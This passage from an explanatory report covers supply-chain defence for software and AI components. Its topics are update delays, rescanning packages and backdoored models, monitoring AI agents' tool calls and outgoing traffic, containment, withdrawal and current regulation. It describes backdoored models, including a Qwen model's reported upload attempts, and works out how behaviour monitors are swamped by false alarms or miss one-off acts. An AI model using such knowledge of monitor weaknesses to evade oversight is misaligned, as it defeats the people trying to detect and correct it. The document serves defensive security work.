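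Waiting adds no inspection, so it helps only if someone else finds the problem and the company hears about it before the wait ends. Willison (2026) recommends waiting in the hope that "someone else" will spot the attack. Paterson's main objection in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (2026) is that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers, and that nobody would be testing if everyone waited.

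Woodruff replies that security firms find most malicious releases, and that they have a commercial reason to scan new packages immediately. The TanStack case supports this, since an outside researcher and a security firm contacted the project within about an hour. Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry notifies maintainers of every new release and holds it for a few days while scanners examine it. That seems better, because it would protect people who never change a setting and alert maintainers to releases they had not made. Woodruff agrees, but thinks it would be hard to take instant publication away from developers who are used to it.

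Delaying updates also delays security fixes, so GitHub's default three-day delay does not apply to security updates. Some of Brockmeier's readers pointed out that an attacker could label a malicious release as a security fix, while others thought the label would attract too much attention.

How long a company should wait depends on how quickly others are likely to find a problem.

| Component or case | Time until someone raised the alarm or the component came down | Effect of a seven-day wait |
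|---|---|---|
| TanStack | About 30 minutes | Would have prevented installation |
| postmark-mcp | About eight days | Might have ended just before the package disappeared |
| event-stream | Almost two months | Would only have delayed the harm |
| NuGet time bombs | A year or more | Would have made no difference |
| A backdoored model | Unknown | Probably very little, because few people search released models |
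| A remote tool server | Varies | Not available, because the vendor decides when to change the code |

GitHub likewise acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, but it is still worthwhile because it places almost no burden on projects and quick attacks are common. Few projects had chosen to wait before GitHub made it the default, however. Tanaka and colleagues found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects with Dependabot had adopted a waiting period between July 2025 and April 2026. Of the general delays they studied, 64.3% were seven days long.

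### Scanning old parts with new detectors

The simplest repeated scan compares the inventory with public lists of known malicious packages. GitHub's list grew by more than 6,500 npm entries in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day, so a package that passed on Monday may be on the list by Friday. A daily comparison takes only moments to run.

eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that public advisories did not cover all the threats in a campaign of eight packages. A company that relies on advisories alone will miss unreported threats, so it also needs to examine the code itself from time to time.

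Rescanning every month is practical for a single company. At 146 seconds a package, the slowest detector in Guo and colleagues' comparison could scan 500 packages in about 20 hours. With a false alarm rate of 1.5%, a detector would wrongly flag seven or eight of them. Reviewers would not need to investigate the same alarms every month, because an unchanged detector should give the same result for an unchanged package. A new detector would raise new alarms, but it would also have a real chance of finding harmful code that the old one missed.

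The possible gain from rescanning is larger for models, whose first audit is weaker. The automatic detector in the Lazarus study missed 8.6% of the edited models. If a second detector missed the same share independently, the two together would miss about 0.7%. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because real detectors often look for similar signs and tend to miss the same models. No public study appears to have rescanned a large collection of approved models and counted the backdoors that only the newer detector found. Until one does, the case for rescanning models depends on the reasonable expectation that detectors will improve.

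Scanning every month with the same tool would mostly waste computing time, so a company should rescan when a substantially different detector comes out or when researchers describe a new way of planting backdoors. Even a long record of clean results would not rule out the backdoors that cryptographers have proved undetectable.

### Monitoring behaviour and outgoing traffic

Monitoring works without anyone guessing the trigger. Its main difficulty is that harmful acts are rare and ordinary ones are extremely common.

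Suppose a large service's agents make a million tool calls a day, and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Even that excellent false alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alerts a day. Investigating them at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people.

The share of alerts that are real is

r × h / (r × h + (1 − r) × f),

where r is the share of calls that are harmful, h is the monitor's hit rate and f is its false alarm rate. Cohere put the Qwen model's upload attempts at fewer than one call in 100,000, which would be at most ten in a million. Even if the monitor caught all ten, only about 1% of its alerts would be real. To bring the false alerts down to ten a day, the company would need a false alarm rate of 0.001%. The monitor in *SilentCall*, at 1.73%, would raise about 17,300.

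The company does not have to read every alert if the harmful behaviour keeps recurring. If staff check a random 100 of the 1,010 alerts each day, they have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten real ones on the first day, and about a 96% chance over three days. If the harm happens only once and produces a single real alert among 1,001, a sample of 100 has only a 10% chance of including it, and sampling on later days does not improve those odds.

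The company can also narrow what it monitors. Reading a password file or sending data to a new destination deserves more attention than formatting a paragraph. If only 20,000 of the million calls were of these kinds, a 0.1% false alarm rate would give 20 alerts a day. But the rate would probably be higher among these calls because they resemble attacks.

Outgoing traffic is easier to judge than behaviour in general, because a company can list the places each component needs to contact and block everything else. A tool server that queries an internal database usually has no reason to contact the internet. The TanStack malware sent stolen credentials through the file-sharing network of a public messaging service. Allowing only listed addresses would have blocked the theft, whereas a list of known malicious addresses probably would not have included that service on the evening of the attack.

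Permitted services can also carry stolen data. The postmark-mcp package sent its hidden copies of emails through the same service that users had installed it to reach. A traffic monitor would have shown normal connections to the right company. Detecting the theft would have required comparing each email's recipients with the ones the user had asked for.

### Routine updates that look like attacks

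Many false alerts come from legitimate updates, which may add a dependency, contact a new address, rewrite a tool description or list a different publisher, just as malicious updates do. Projects that maintain many related packages often release them together, so even TanStack's burst of releases within a few minutes would not be suspicious by itself.

The material stolen from OpenAI in the attack, for example, came from repositories that contained the certificates it uses to sign its applications. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but decided to re-sign all its applications with new ones. A monitor that checks for signature changes would have alerted customers to a legitimate security measure. A criminal with a fake application could have explained its new signature the same way.

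To settle such a case, the customer needs confirmation from a source the attacker does not control, such as an announcement on the company's website. The monitor can't settle it by examining the file more closely. Publishers could reduce the confusion by announcing changes in advance, in a machine-readable notice signed with a key that is not stored on their build system. The monitor would then need to send an alert only when a component changed without notice or in a way the notice did not describe.

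Companies can learn what is normal for each component, but this baseline takes time to build and an update can make it obsolete. A monitor that ignored all changes for a day after each update would avoid many false alerts, but it would also miss any harmful change during the period when one is most likely.

### Why containment belongs beside monitoring

Monitoring can limit harm that continues for weeks, such as copying every email, but it may come too late for an act that needs to succeed only once. Grafana Labs, a software company that used TanStack, reports in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the malicious code first ran on its machines at 19:21, within about a minute of the first malicious release. The credentials had leaked by the time the public warning came, almost half an hour later.

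A monitor can prevent a one-off harmful act only if it checks each call before it runs and blocks the suspicious ones. False alarms then interrupt people's work. At a million calls a day, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would stop 1,000 legitimate actions. Companies that can't accept this will probably let the monitor raise alerts without blocking calls, which leaves them unprotected against one-off acts.

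Containment works without an alert. For the coding agent in the earlier example, practical limits would include the following:

- The agent works in a sandbox that holds only the project it is editing, with no passwords or keys for other systems.
- The sandbox can contact only a short list of addresses.
- Package installation scripts are off unless someone has approved them, a measure that the GitHub Advisory Database also recommends as a temporary defence.
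- Credentials last for minutes or hours and allow only the task at hand.
- A person confirms anything that is hard to reverse, such as publishing software, deleting data or sending money.

Short-lived credentials could have done much to protect Grafana Labs. After a leak, the company replaced the credentials it believed attackers had taken but missed one. The attackers first used that credential 60 hours after the leak, then copied all the company's code and demanded a ransom. If the credential had expired after a day, it would have been useless by then. The attackers might have acted sooner if they had known about the deadline, but they would have had far less time to search for something valuable.

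Limits can fail too. TanStack had tried to keep code from strangers separate from its trusted processes, and the person who set up the separation had written down that intention. But the two sides still shared a storage area, and the attack went through it. A company should therefore test the limits it sets by trying to cross them, and repeat the test when it adds a tool or changes a permission. This test does not depend on finding anything wrong with the component itself.

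A backdoored model can do harm without exceeding its permissions, so the company still needs to review the agent's code before using it, preferably with human reviewers or a different model.

### Withdrawing a component and undoing its effects

When a check finds a problem, the company has to stop using the component everywhere. It can't rely on the publisher or the registry to do this. TanStack could not remove most of the malicious versions from npm, because npm does not let maintainers delete a package that other packages depend on. TanStack could only mark those versions as unsafe and ask npm's staff to remove them, so people could still install them for hours longer.

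A company needs its own way of blocking a component, such as an internal store that all packages and models must pass through. The company should also keep the last version it trusted. Most of the compromised TanStack packages had a clean version from March, so users could return to it immediately. Returning to an earlier model is harder if the company has since built its prompts and tools around the new one, and impossible if the earlier model was rented and the provider has retired it.

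Undoing what the component did takes much more work. Grafana Labs suspended all its GitHub applications on 17 May and stopped all non-critical code changes the next day. Its engineers scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering, audited 280 applications and reviewed 2,300 proposed changes in one critical repository alone. They began to lift the freeze after eight days. An outside investigation, which finished on 18 June, found no altered code and no access to customers' production systems, but nobody could retrieve the code the attackers had copied.

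Withdrawal can be slow even when a company knows what to do. OpenAI, for example, announced the incident on 13 May but planned to cancel the old certificate only on 12 June, because cancelling it sooner could have stopped customers from opening genuine Mac applications. In the meantime, it blocked the approval of any new software signed with that certificate.

A company that withdraws a backdoored model would have to review everything the model had written or approved since its adoption, and retrain any model that had learned from its output. It can do this only if it kept records of which model did what. The NuGet time bombs waited for years, so logs kept for only 90 days would not cover the period needed. Keeping full logs for years is expensive and creates a new target for thieves, but a permanent record of only versions, files changed and outside addresses contacted would be much smaller.

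### What the rules require in late 2026

The main rules differ in whether they look at components or at the finished system.

| Rule | Applies to | Treatment of components | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Software and connected devices sold in the EU | Manufacturers must take due care over third-party parts and keep an inventory of at least the direct dependencies | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 |
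| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | AI used for purposes such as hiring, credit and medical devices | Mainly the whole system, with some duties for suppliers of parts | Originally due on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices; the European Commission proposed a delay |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services for US federal agencies | The whole service, including the parts inside its boundary | A condition of approval |
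| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation | Recommends regular monitoring of third-party resources and pre-trained models | Voluntary |

The Cyber Resilience Act deals most directly with components. As Trent notes, manufacturers already have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. From December 2027, they will also have to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, including those in third-party components. However, the component inventory the Act requires need not cover the dependencies of dependencies, which is where the Mastra malware was.

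The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it for as long as it is in use and to protect it against poisoned data and tampered pre-trained components. Suppliers of parts must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs, but the Act exempts most free, open-source parts other than general-purpose models. Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, which is short compared with the delays in the NuGet packages.

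In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until as late as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In June 2026, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) still described the Act's duties that parallel the G7 inventory as not yet in effect. The G7 guidance is voluntary.

FedRAMP's established process requires monthly scans for known weaknesses and a yearly independent assessment, and since 2025 the programme has been moving towards more automated evidence. This is continuous checking, but known software weaknesses are different from triggers in a model's weights. NIST's wider catalogue of security controls includes component inventories, integrity checks and provenance, and agencies choose controls based on how much harm a system's failure would cause.

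Most of these duties probably don't apply to the company with the coding agent. It built the agent for its own programmers and does not sell it, and helping people write code is not normally a high-risk use under the AI Act. Some of its suppliers will have duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, which should make inventories and security fixes easier to get. None of these rules specifies how often anyone must rescan a model's weights for backdoors, so the company has to decide that itself.
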